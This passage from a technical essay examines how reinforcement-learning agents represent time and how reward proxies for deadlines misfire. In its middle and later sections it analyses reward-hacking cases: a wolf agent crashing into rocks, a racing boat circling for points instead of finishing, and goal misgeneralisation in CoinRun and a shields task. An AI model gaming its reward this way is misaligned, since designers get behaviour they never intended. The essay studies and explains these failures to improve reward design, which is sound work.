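Chronocooked also includes a temporal bisection task, in which the agent judges an interval instead of producing one. During training, the oven runs for a short or a long interval and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent must deliver the soup to one counter after a short interval and to another after a long one. Trying the oven constantly does not help, because the reward depends on the choice of counter.

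Pednekar and colleagues tested 14 pairs of durations. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, the non-recurrent network told short from long in 8%, the 125-unit CTRNN in 75%, the 256-unit CTRNN in 94%, and the larger LSTMs in 98% to 100%. Only about a fifth of the 8-unit networks learned to deliver soup, but all of those also told the durations apart.

When also tested on durations between the two trained ones, the larger recurrent networks chose the "long" counter more often as the interval grew, following an S-shaped curve similar to that of humans. In humans, the bisection point, where both answers are equally likely, follows the arithmetic mean of the two trained durations and is at most about 90% of it. In the agents, it followed the geometric mean and was at most about 1.2 times that mean. For durations of 2 and 32 steps, the arithmetic mean is 17 and the geometric mean is 8. By these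 rules, a person would switch to "long" at around 15 steps and an agent below 10.

The bisection point alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. A switch at the geometric mean could indicate that the agent represents time on a logarithmic scale, on which 8 is halfway between 2 and 32. The leaky ramp also gives almost the same result. Its activity is 0.19 at step 2 and 0.97 at step 32, and it passes the point halfway between those values just after step 8.

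According to Weber's law, the smallest difference in duration that a person can notice grows in proportion to the duration. The CTRNNs violated this law when the long duration was three times the short one. The results for the LSTMs were inconclusive.

Timing several ovens at once was much harder if they started at different times. With different start times, 50% of CTRNN runs and 38% of LSTM runs learned to time two ovens, and none learned to time three. When all three started together, 56% of runs succeeded. One ramp is enough to time ovens that start together, but otherwise the agent needs several clocks or has to remember when each oven started.

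### Training on short segments

Much longer intervals are a problem for training. Training adjusts a recurrent network by calculating how its earlier states affected later outputs. This requires storing what happened at every step, so designers often divide the agent's experience into segments and trace these effects back only to the start of each segment.

Suppose a segment is 20 steps long, a cue appears at step 5 and the agent should respond at step 50. The response falls in the segment that covers steps 41 to 60. An update from this segment can change how the network uses the information in its state at step 41, but not how it stored the cue at step 5. If the state at step 41 has no trace of the cue, this update cannot teach the network to keep one.

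An agent can sometimes learn intervals longer than the segment. If the network's state carries over between segments, a ramp learned on 15-step intervals may keep rising past step 20. Value estimates can also pass information about a reward back to earlier segments, provided that the state still distinguishes the relevant situations. An untrained recurrent network may also contain a usable clock, as the frozen LSTM of Deverett and colleagues did. Without any of these, intervals longer than the segment are hard to learn.

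Even within a segment, the effect of an earlier state can become too weak to guide training. If each step preserves 90% of a change in the state, 12% remains after 20 steps and 0.003% after 100. An LSTM reduces this problem, which is one reason Lin and colleagues used it.

### A memory that allows for stretched time

If a memory has fixed weights, training does not have to discover how to retain the past. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built such a memory from a neuroscience model. Its first layer holds many traces of the input, which fade at different speeds:

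$$F_{s,t} = e^{-s}F_{s,t-1} + f_t.$$

Here $f_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $s$ sets how fast a trace fades. After a brief event, every trace starts at its strongest and then fades. A second layer combines traces that fade at similar speeds to produce units that peak later. For example, suppose one trace keeps 90% of its strength at each step and another keeps 80%. Their difference, $0.9^t - 0.8^t$, is 0 at the time of the event, rises until step 6 and then falls.

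The second layer thus forms a sequence of time cells. Units that peak later also stay active for longer, so the memory is less precise for events further in the past. The spread of a unit's activity is $1/\sqrt{k+1}$ of its peak time, where $k$ is a number the designer chooses. With $k = 24$, the spread is 20% of the peak time.

The peak times form a geometric series, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Six units then cover 32 steps, whereas a sequence with one unit per step would need 32. This spacing also has a useful effect when every duration in a task becomes longer. If two events happened 2 and 8 steps ago, they mainly activate the second and fourth units. If everything takes four times as long, the events are 8 and 32 steps in the past and mainly activate the fourth and sixth units. The pattern is the same but has moved two places along the sequence. In general, stretching time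 by a factor $a$ moves the pattern by

$$\Delta = \frac{\ln a}{\ln \rho}$$

places, where $\rho$ is the ratio between neighbouring peak times, which is 2 in this example.

A convolutional layer can recognise the pattern in either position because it applies the same filter along the whole sequence. A pooling step combines the results across positions, so the output is nearly the same at both speeds. With one unit per step, the active units would move from positions 2 and 8 to positions 8 and 32. The distance between them would grow from 6 to 24, and a filter that fitted the first pattern would not fit the second.

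Kabir and colleagues compared this scale-invariant memory with an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network. Their tasks included sorting intervals into short and long, choosing the longer of two intervals and reproducing an interval to within 20%. They report that agents with the scale-invariant memory learned robustly across a wide range of time scales, unlike those with an LSTM. The 20% tolerance suits a memory whose errors grow in proportion to the interval, because such a memory would have more trouble meeting a fixed tolerance of a few steps at long durations.

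The range of peak times limits how far a task can stretch. In the example with six units, doubling the time again would put the older event 64 steps in the past, beyond the last peak. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that such edge effects make the invariance imperfect.

Ignoring the time scale can also be a disadvantage. At the gate, the agent has to leave at step 10, not step 40, so it needs to know the actual duration. The designer can preserve this information by leaving out the pooling step, so the position of the pattern still indicates how much time has passed.

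The memory also does not change how quickly rewards lose value with delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away counts for 67% of its full value. If the task becomes ten times slower, the same reward is 400 steps away and counts for about 2%, even if the agent's memory represents the longer interval just as well.

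## Rewards that stand in for a deadline and the behaviour they produce

An agent with a good internal clock can tell step 10 from step 9, but it will act on the difference only if the difference affects its reward. Designers often leave the deadline out of the reward and use something simpler, such as a penalty for every step, a discount factor, a bonus for surviving or points awarded along the way. Each of these can make an agent act at the wrong time even if it knows the time exactly.

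In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues observe that many designers reward speed when the task is to meet a fixed deadline. They warn that this leads to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through behaviour its designer did not want. They add that a fast controller can miss a deadline that a slow one meets.

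### A penalty for every step

Suppose the designer of the gate drops the penalty of 20 for being inside when it shuts, and instead charges a constant penalty $c$ for each step inside. The agent still earns 1 per step for its work there. If it leaves at step $k$, its return is

$$(k-1)(1-c),$$

and if it never leaves, its return is $10(1-c)$.

With $c = 0.9$, the agent gains a net 0.1 for each step inside. Leaving at step 10 earns 0.9 and never leaving earns 1.0, so the agent never leaves. With $c = 1.1$, it loses a net 0.1 for each step inside, so it leaves at step 1. At exactly $c = 1$, every choice earns 0. No constant penalty makes step 10 the single best time to leave, even if the agent has a clock.

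A bonus for leaving would help. With $c = 0.9$ and a bonus of 0.5, leaving at step 10 earns 1.4, while never leaving still earns 1.0. But this works only because the agent can't collect the bonus after the gate shuts. The bonus, not the step penalty, makes the reward depend on the deadline again.

A step penalty makes sense if each step of delay is equally harmful, for example because a robot burns fuel while it moves. It can also make an agent punctual as a side effect of making it hurry. It causes problems when the agent can escape the penalty without doing the task.

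Say the goal pays $R$, the agent reaches it with probability $P$, and an attempt lasts $n$ steps on average at a cost of $c$ per step. A quick exit costs $K$. The attempt is worth $PR - cn$ and the exit is worth $-K$, so the exit wins when

$$PR < cn - K.$$

A larger penalty $c$ makes the agent hurry more, but it also makes giving up more attractive, especially early in training when $P$ is small.

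### The wolf and the rock

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises an article from the Chinese outlet AI Era about a game that went viral on the Chinese web, in which wolves had to learn to catch sheep. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock and 0.1 points for each second of delay. The designers trained the wolves for 20,000 iterations and found that they were getting worse at hunting. The wolves had learned to run into a rock and die, which lost fewer points than chasing a sheep and failing to catch it.

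With these values, and ignoring the time it takes to reach the rock, crashing is better when

$$10P < 0.1n - 1,$$

where $n$ is the average length of a hunt in seconds. A wolf that never catches anything should crash if the hunt would otherwise last more than 10 seconds. If hunts last 30 seconds, it should crash unless it succeeds in at least 20% of them, and at 60 seconds it needs to succeed in half.

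An untrained wolf will usually be below these thresholds, so the reward favours crashing into the rock. A skilled wolf does better by hunting. If it catches a sheep in 90% of hunts and a hunt lasts 20 seconds on average, hunting earns 9 − 2 = 7, far more than the −1 for crashing. A wolf that crashes early also gets little practice at hunting, so it may stay unskilled for a long time.

This fits what Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video: the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolves learned to catch sheep. Their later success suggests that successful hunting scored higher than crashing all along, and that the reward mainly made hunting harder to learn, although ChinAI presents the game as a misspecified AI system. The account is second-hand and doesn't give the length of an episode, so one can't calculate how good a wolf had to be at hunting to score more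 than it would by crashing.

The designers could have removed the incentive to crash by making the crash penalty larger than the total time penalty for an episode. With a 60-second limit, for example, the crash penalty would have to exceed 6. Reducing the time penalty to 0.01 per second would also have worked, because a failed 60-second hunt would then carry a total penalty of 0.6, compared with 1 for a crash.

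*Specification Gaming Examples* lists systems that satisfied the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It includes another early exit, by an agent playing Road Runner that killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.

### Discounting as a chance of sudden death

Some designers rely on the discount factor to make an agent hurry. Suppose rewards count in full but the episode continues after each step only with probability $\gamma$. The agent then collects a reward $k$ steps later with probability $\gamma^k$, so its expected return equals the discounted return. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step. This risk gives the agent a reason to collect rewards early, but it doesn't set a particular step by which the agent must finish.

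The table compares a real deadline at step 100 with two substitutes. Each column gives the value of reaching a goal with a reward of 1, measured from the start of the episode.

| Step at which the agent reaches the goal | Deadline at step 100 | Discount factor 0.99 | Penalty of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.366 | −0.01 |
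| 200 | 0 | 0.14 | −1 |

Under the deadline, the agent loses no reward for the first 99 steps of delay, then loses all of it at the next step. With either substitute, it loses no more at that last step than at any earlier one.

Discounting can be a poor substitute for a deadline when the faster option is riskier. Suppose a robot can take a short route that succeeds 90% of the time in 10 steps and otherwise ends in a crash, or a long one that always succeeds in 40 steps. If the deadline is step 50, it should take the long route. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.81$ and the long one $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, so the agent accepts a 10% chance of crashing to save time it doesn't need.

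Raising the discount factor to 0.999 makes the long route better, with a value of about 0.96 against 0.89 for the short route. But if the deadline then moves to step 30, the agent still takes the long route and misses the deadline every time. The two routes are equal at a discount factor of about 0.9965. The designer has to choose a discount factor on the correct side of this value for each deadline, which requires knowing the routes and their risks in advance.

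In the Queue of Cars, no discount factor produces the right behaviour. Suppose the designer removes the time limit and relies on discounting to get the car to its exit. Let $A$ be the value of being one slot further on. An agent that keeps queueing until it advances gets $0.5\gamma A/(1-0.5\gamma)$, and one that keeps overtaking gets $0.8\gamma A/(1-0.1\gamma)$. Queueing is better when

$$\gamma > \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.857.$$

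The value of $A$ cancels out, so the agent prefers the same action in every slot. With a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 it always queues, and with 0.8 it always overtakes. The best policy with a clock switches between the two actions as time runs out, but discounting gives the agent no reason to do so.

Discounting makes an agent hurry towards rewards, but it also makes the agent put off costs. Imagine a job that the agent must finish by step 10 to avoid a penalty of 20 at that step. Each attempt costs 5 and fails one time in ten. Without discounting, the agent should start at step 1, because it can't save anything by waiting and may need the extra attempts. With a discount factor of 0.9, working backwards gives a different plan:

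- At step 10, an attempt costs 5 plus an expected 2 for the risk of failure, or 7 in total, which is better than the full penalty of 20.
- At step 9, an attempt costs 5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 7 = 5.63 and waiting costs 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the agent should try.
- At step 8, an attempt costs about 5.51 and waiting costs 0.9 × 5.63 ≈ 5.07, so the agent should wait. The same holds at every earlier step.

The discounted agent leaves itself two attempts and misses the deadline in 1% of episodes, while the undiscounted agent has ten attempts and almost never misses it.

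### A bonus for staying alive

Simulated walking robots often earn a small bonus for each step they stay upright, because early in training they fall before they can earn anything else. A bonus of $b$ per step, collected forever, is worth

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward $b$ for each step it waits, and finishing the task gives a reward $R$ and ends the episode. If the agent finishes now, it gets $R$. If it waits one step and then finishes, it gets $b + \gamma R$. Waiting is better when $R$ is less than $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

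If the reward for finishing a task is 50, the agent gets 50 by finishing now and 1 + 49.5 = 50.5 by waiting one step and then finishing. It faces the same comparison at the next step, so it never finishes. Even if it had only one chance to finish, it could make up for the lost 50 by surviving another 69 steps. If the reward is 150, the agent finishes immediately. As with the step penalty at the gate, the designer can adjust the numbers to make the agent finish immediately or never, but not at a time in between.

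A time limit changes the result for an agent with a clock, which can stall until the last possible step and then finish.

The one-legged Hopper of Pardo and colleagues, which stood still when it had no clock and a discount factor of 1, may be an example of this. Standing still gives up the reward for moving forward, but it avoids falls, which end the bonus. In an invented example, a robot earns 1 per step for standing and 2 per step for moving, with a 1% chance of falling at each step when it moves. Over 300 steps without discounting, standing earns 300 and moving about 190. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth about 95 and moving about 99, because the later bonuses it would lose in a fall have less weight. The hidden time limit also disturbed the Hopper's training, so the bonus was probably not the only reason it stood still.

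*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simpler case from 2018. A simulated robot was supposed to make pancakes, but it learned to throw the pancake as high as possible, which maximised the time before it hit the ground.

### Points that come back

A designer can also reward progress along the way and expect the agent to collect the points on its way to the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of this kind. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

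The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It turned in a large circle and hit the targets repeatedly, catching fire, colliding with other boats and going the wrong way on the track. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, and OpenAI says no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

The agent timed its circle so that it reached the targets just as they reappeared. It never finished the race because finishing earned no reward.

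A time penalty would not have fixed this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a full course has 40 targets worth 1 point each and takes 100 seconds, while circling earns 3 points every 6 seconds. The course then earns 0.4 points per second and circling earns 0.5. A penalty of 0.45 points per second leaves circling with a small net gain but gives the course a net loss of 5 points. At 0.6 per second both lose points, and the best plan is to end the episode quickly, as the wolf did. A reward for finishing could work instead, but in a 300-second episode it would have to exceed 110 points, because circling earns 150 and the course only 40.

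Other agents have found similar loops. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes one that stayed on the first floor in the game Elevator Action and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. Another exploited a bug in Montezuma's Revenge to stay in a treasure room and collect unlimited points instead of moving on to the next level. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, which let the robot touch the ball as often as possible.

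*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two reward functions that don't rank every policy identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn, so even a carefully chosen proxy is open to this problem in principle unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

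Useful unhackable pairs do always exist, however, when the set of policies is finite or includes only deterministic policies. For instance, if a robot can reach its goal only in 20 steps or in 80, and the deadline is step 50, a step penalty ranks the two options correctly. The penalty no longer ranks the options correctly if the designer adds a third that takes 10 steps and sometimes ends in a crash.

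### A deadline that never moved

An agent can also learn the wrong rule from a reward that matches the objective exactly during training. The original gate, with its penalty of 20, gives the highest return for leaving at step 10, which is what the designer wants. But if the gate closes after step 10 in every training episode, "leave before the gate shuts" and "leave after nine steps inside" earn the same reward, so training can't favour either rule.

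Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely coincided with its intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

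The coin experiment is only an analogy, because the coin has a fixed place rather than a fixed time like the gate. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to timing. Its agent moved around a grid, earning 1 for each apple and losing 1 for each attack by a monster. It could also pick up shields. An attack on an agent with a shield destroyed both the shield and the monster, so shields were useful only while monsters remained.

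Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters nearly always remained at the end of 25 steps, so collecting shields was useful throughout training. In testing, the agents went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when they should have switched to apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did switch. The reward was correct in both cases, but the short time limit had kept the first group from experiencing the part of the task where shields no longer mattered.

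A clock input can contribute to the same problem. If the time limit never varies, an agent that observes elapsed time can learn to act at a particular clock reading without learning how much time is left. The Hopper's final leap likewise made sense only for the time limit it had trained with.

### Moving the deadline, removing the cue

Several tests can tell these rules apart. In one hypothetical version of the gate, a lamp lights up on the last safe step, and three agents have each earned a perfect 9 in training. One counts ten steps from when the episode resets, one counts ten steps from when the gate opens, and one leaves when the lamp comes on. In training the gate opens immediately, so all three leave at step 10.

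The table shows what each agent would earn if the designer changed the task but did not train the agents further. In the delayed start, the agent waits outside for three steps without reward, and then the gate opens for ten steps.

| Test | Counts from reset | Counts from opening | Waits for the lamp | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate shuts after step 6, lamp at step 6 | −14 | −14 | 5 | 5 |
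| Gate shuts after step 15, lamp at step 15 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| No lamp | 9 | 9 | −10 | 9 |
| Delayed start | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lamp comes on at step 5, gate unchanged | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

Telling the agents apart takes more than one test. Moving the deadline and the lamp together shows which two agents are counting, but not whether the third responds to the lamp or the deadline. Removing the lamp or lighting it early shows that. Delaying the start shows whether an agent counts from the reset or from the opening, because the two counts always agree if every episode starts the same way.

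A failure is evidence about the agent's goal only if the agent can tell when the new deadline is. The designer should look at the step on which the agent acts as well as its reward. If the gate shuts after step 15 and the agent still leaves at exactly step 10, it has probably learned a duration. If it leaves at a different step each time, it may just be confused by an unfamiliar situation.

Some of the timing experiments already included tests of this kind. For example, the agent with the four-frame rhythm was shown a blank video, and Deverett and colleagues tested their agents on intervals that were not used in training.

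The same changes can serve as training. If the gate shuts after step 6 in 2% of episodes, with the lamp as a warning, an agent that counts to ten scores 19 points less in each of them than one that watches the lamp, or 0.38 points less per episode on average. If the gate shuts after step 15 instead, the difference is 5 points, or 0.1 per episode on average. Early deadlines therefore give the agent a stronger incentive to abandon its count than late ones. But this training only teaches the agent to watch the lamp. To learn anything more general, it would also need episodes in which the lamp is missing or wrong.

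### Why designers keep using proxies

Designers have good reason to accept these risks, because a reward given only for meeting the deadline may be too rare to learn from. Suppose the agent at the gate gets a reward of 1 for leaving on exactly step 10 and nothing otherwise. An untrained agent that leaves with a probability of one half at each step earns this reward once in 1,024 episodes on average, or about once in a million if the target is step 20. Until the agent first earns the reward, every return is zero and it has no evidence that any action is better than another. Liu and colleagues also note that such sparse rewards can prevent training from settling on a good policy.

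Proxies give the agent something to learn from at every step, and OpenAI says they often work well. It suggests supplementing them with human demonstrations or human feedback. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitated people would try to finish too, and a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

Another answer keeps the frequent rewards but removes their influence on the final policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to its goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

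$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so all the terms in the middle cancel. The extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it depends only on the starting state. If the potential of the final state is zero, every policy receives the same total from shaping, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

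Potential-based shaping removes the net reward for going in circles. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a 1998 bicycle agent that was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for moving away from it, so it learned to ride around the goal in a stable loop. If each loop takes the bicycle 5 metres closer and then 5 metres further away, the agent is rewarded for 5 metres of progress every time. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, it gains 5 on the way in and loses 5 on the way out. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

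### The potential at the end of the episode

The requirement that the last potential is zero is easy to overlook, and it matters most in tasks with a deadline. Consider a robot that starts 10 cells from its goal and earns 1 for reaching it by step 50. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, and there is no discounting. The robot can choose between two routes:

- **The corridor** is safe but too long. At step 50 the robot is always one cell short of the goal.
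- **The shortcut** gets the robot to the goal in half of all episodes. In the other half it ends up back at the start.

The shortcut is better, since the corridor never succeeds. But suppose the designer keeps the ordinary potential when time runs out. The agent then earns −1 + 10 = 9 from shaping if it takes the corridor. If it takes the shortcut, it earns 11 when it succeeds (10 from shaping plus 1 for the goal) and 0 when it fails, for an average of 5.5. The agent therefore learns to take the corridor, where it always gets close to the goal but never reaches it in time.

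If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, both routes earn 10 from shaping. The corridor is worth 10 and the shortcut 10.5. Even a robot that is back at the start when time runs out receives a large reward, 0 − (−10) = 10, on its last step. This brings its shaping total from 0 up to the 10 that every other route earns, so it gains no shaping advantage by failing.

If a time limit exists only for training, however, the task continues after the cut-off, so the designer should keep the ordinary potential of the last state and let the learner bootstrap from that state's estimated value. In the shaped task, a state's value is its original value minus its potential, so the estimate already subtracts the potential that the final shaping reward added.

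The potential can also depend on time if the step number is part of the state. Without discounting, a potential of $-ct$ after $t$ steps gives the agent a penalty of $c$ at every step, just like an ordinary step penalty. But the final potential must be zero, so the agent gets the whole sum back when the episode ends. An ordinary step penalty influences the agent's timing because it is never returned. With the shaping potential, a wolf would have no reason to run into a rock, since dying early would not reduce its total penalty, and it would have no extra reason to hurry.

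The argument also covers agents without a clock, because shaping adds the same total reward to every policy, with or without memory. Such an agent may still learn more slowly if the potential depends on time, since it will receive different rewards in situations that look the same to it.

Shaping also preserves the best policy under the original reward when that policy isn't what the designer wanted. If the gate's only reward is a constant penalty per step, the agent's best choice is to leave at step 1, whatever potential the designer adds. Shaping can help an agent learn to meet a deadline only if the original reward includes that deadline.

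## Stating the deadline exactly in the task

A designer can write a deadline into the reward, for example by giving the agent 10 points if it is at its goal by step $T$ and nothing otherwise. The agent needs information about how much time is left to earn this reward reliably.

### Fast enough or as fast as possible

Liu and colleagues define deadline-safe and as-soon-as-possible policies for a system in which the outcome of every action is certain. From every permitted starting state, a deadline-safe policy must reach the goal by step $T$, and an as-soon-as-possible policy must reach it in the fewest steps possible. If the task includes an unsafe region, both policies must stay out of it until the deadline, even after reaching the goal.

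Their proof that the two kinds differ uses two states, A and B. The agent starts at A, where it can stay or move to B, and has two steps to reach B. It arrives at step 1 if it moves at once, or at step 2 if it stays once and then moves. Both policies are deadline-safe, but only the first is as fast as possible.

The second policy takes different actions in A at different steps, so it needs a clock or memory. But the formal definitions let a policy depend only on the current state. A deterministic policy of that kind either leaves A immediately or never leaves, so the two sets are the same in this example. Adding a third state on a two-step detour from A to B repairs the proof.

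Liu and colleagues also prove that an as-soon-as-possible policy meets every feasible deadline in such a system. This weakens their claim that rewarding speed leads to reward hacking, since a perfectly trained fast agent may waste energy by hurrying but still does the task. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) similarly shows that, in route planning with fixed travel times, arriving on time is the same problem as finding the shortest path.

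### When the fastest choice is late

The claim is much stronger when travel times are random. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a commuter who can drive, cycle or take the train. Driving has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train takes 37 minutes with probability 0.9. If it is late, it comes within the next 3 minutes with probability 0.9, so the commuter arrives within 40 minutes in 99% of cases.

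If every further delay follows the same pattern, the train takes about 37.3 minutes on average. This is slower than the car's average, but the train is good enough for a commuter who needs at least a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes. If the deadline is 45 minutes, the train is on time in 99.9% of cases and the bicycle, the slowest option, is always on time. A reward for a low average time favours the car under both deadlines, and more training would not change that.

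However, Randour and colleagues note that some memoryless policy always minimises average time, and that a computer can find it efficiently. Maximising the chance of arriving on time can instead require the policy to remember how much time has passed. They therefore pair each state with the time used so far, as in the gate example, and use a single "too late" marker for any time past the deadline.

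The number of copies of each state grows with the deadline. A 40-minute deadline needs 41 copies if the clock counts minutes and 2,401 if it counts seconds, plus the marker. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so probably no efficient method works for all cases.

*R2L* (2025), for example, trains an agent to find a route to a target node within a time budget. The best move from each node depends on how much of the budget remains, so the policy shifts between faster moves and more reliable ones as the budget changes. From every starting node, the best achievable chance of arriving on time rises with the budget.

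### Paying every punctual policy the same

A reward of 10 at the deadline treats all punctual policies equally, but an untrained agent seldom earns it when the goal is many moves away. Liu and colleagues first consider adding a reward for progress. If $d(s)$ is the number of moves from state $s$ to the goal, the agent receives

$$d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t)$$

at every step, except that at step $T$ it receives 10 instead if it is at the goal. They argue that this makes the fastest policy better than every other deadline-safe policy.

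Their example supports only a small part of that argument. In it, the goal is three moves away and the deadline is step 5. The table compares, without discounting, the progress reward and the balanced reward they propose instead.

| Agent's behaviour | Progress reward, steps 1 to 5 | Total | Balanced reward, steps 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 10 | 13 | 1, 1, 10, −1, −1 | 10 |
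| Arrives at step 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 13 | 0, 1, 1, 10, −2 | 10 |
| Arrives at step 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 10 | 12 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 8 | 10 |
| Stops one move short | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

With the progress reward, the agent scores less only if it arrives at the last step, because the 10 replaces the reward for the final move. Discounting would give it a real incentive to hurry.

The balanced reward gives 10 on arrival and then subtracts the earlier progress rewards over the remaining steps. For the totals to be equal, each deduction has to be the amount not yet subtracted, divided by the number of steps left. The printed formula divides the original sum instead. Taken literally, it would deduct 1 and then 2 after an arrival at step 3, leaving a total of 9 instead of 10.

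An agent that misses the deadline keeps its progress rewards under this scheme. If the goal were 20 moves away, stopping one move short would earn 19, and arriving only 10. A second version removes this problem. Before arrival, the agent pays a penalty equal to its distance from the goal at each step. It later gets these penalties back whether or not it succeeds, and success then adds 10 while failure subtracts 10. If $P$ is the chance of arriving on time, the expected return is

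$$V = 10P - 10(1-P) = 20P - 10.$$

A higher return therefore always means a higher chance of meeting the deadline, including when outcomes are random.

Taking rewards back makes the current reward depend on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues therefore define a new decision process, the R-MDP, whose state contains the system's state, the remaining time, the history of rewards and a flag for whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent thus receives the remaining time as an input, as the PPO agents with a clock did.

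For a motor with three state variables and a deadline of 30 steps, the agent needs 35 inputs, 30 of them for the reward history. An older method, which stores the whole sequence of motor states instead, would need 90 numbers for the history alone. But each partial reward depends only on how much of the total remains to be given, so a single number could replace the 30.

Potential-based shaping could do the same more simply. With a final potential of zero and a reward of 10 for arriving by the deadline, every success in the three-move example earns 13 and every failure earns 3. The return again depends only on whether the agent arrives on time, and the agent needs only the remaining time and the arrival flag, not its reward history.

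### What the guarantee covers

Because $V = 20P - 10$, a learner whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible has an on-time probability within $\varepsilon/20$ of the best possible. Liu and colleagues give the example of a learner with a 95% chance of coming within 1 point of the best return. It then has at least a 95% chance of coming within 5 percentage points of the best on-time rate.

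This step is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to find a learner with such a guarantee about its return. The paper uses delayed Gaussian process Q-learning (DGPQ), which works with continuous states but only a finite set of actions. The number of training samples it needs depends on how many small regions it takes to cover the state space, and this grows quickly with the number of variables. In the theorem, the regions cover the original state space, although the agent learns in the larger R-MDP.

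The conversion also requires a discount factor of 1. The guarantee is relative to the best policy, so if that policy meets the deadline in only 60% of cases, a policy that meets it in 55% satisfies the guarantee.

To test the guarantee, Liu and colleagues trained DGPQ to turn a simulated motor to a target position within 100 steps, or 5 seconds, using six possible control inputs. The success rate peaked at 98% after the seventh training episode and then fluctuated. They regard this as validation because no policy can exceed 100%. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they estimated the rate from only 50 random starting points. A 98% rate therefore means 49 successes, and a policy with a true rate of 93% would do at least that well about one time in eight. Picking the peak of a fluctuating curve also makes a good result more likely. Testing a guarantee about 95% of training runs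 would also require many runs.

### Results on two control tasks

For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues used SAC, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The agents had to turn the motor or bring a rigid body, such as a satellite, to the right orientation. One baseline based its reward on the distance to the target, and the other on how well the agent's path satisfied a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach the target within 15 steps". The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each agent reached the target on time and avoided any unsafe region.

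| Task | Deadline in steps | Balanced reward | Logic-based reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, with unsafe region | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| | 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Orientation | 15 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 8.8 |
| | 20 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| | 30 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 10.2 |
| Orientation, with unsafe region | 15 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| | 20 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
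| | 30 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The balanced reward did best in every row, and its lead over the logic-based reward was smallest at the longest deadline. Liu and colleagues say the logic-based reward encourages agents to hurry, which makes a distant deadline easy to meet.

But hurrying should help most when the deadline is tight. If the simulated systems are deterministic, as the definitions assume, a perfectly trained fast agent would meet every deadline that any agent could. The gap at 15 steps therefore probably comes from differences in how well the rewards worked for training, not from a conflict between speed and punctuality. The new method changed both the reward and the agent's state, and no test separates their effects. Testing an agent with the old reward and the remaining time as an input would have shown how much the balanced reward contributed. The tables also don't show how much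 the results varied between training runs.

### Clocks inside the reward

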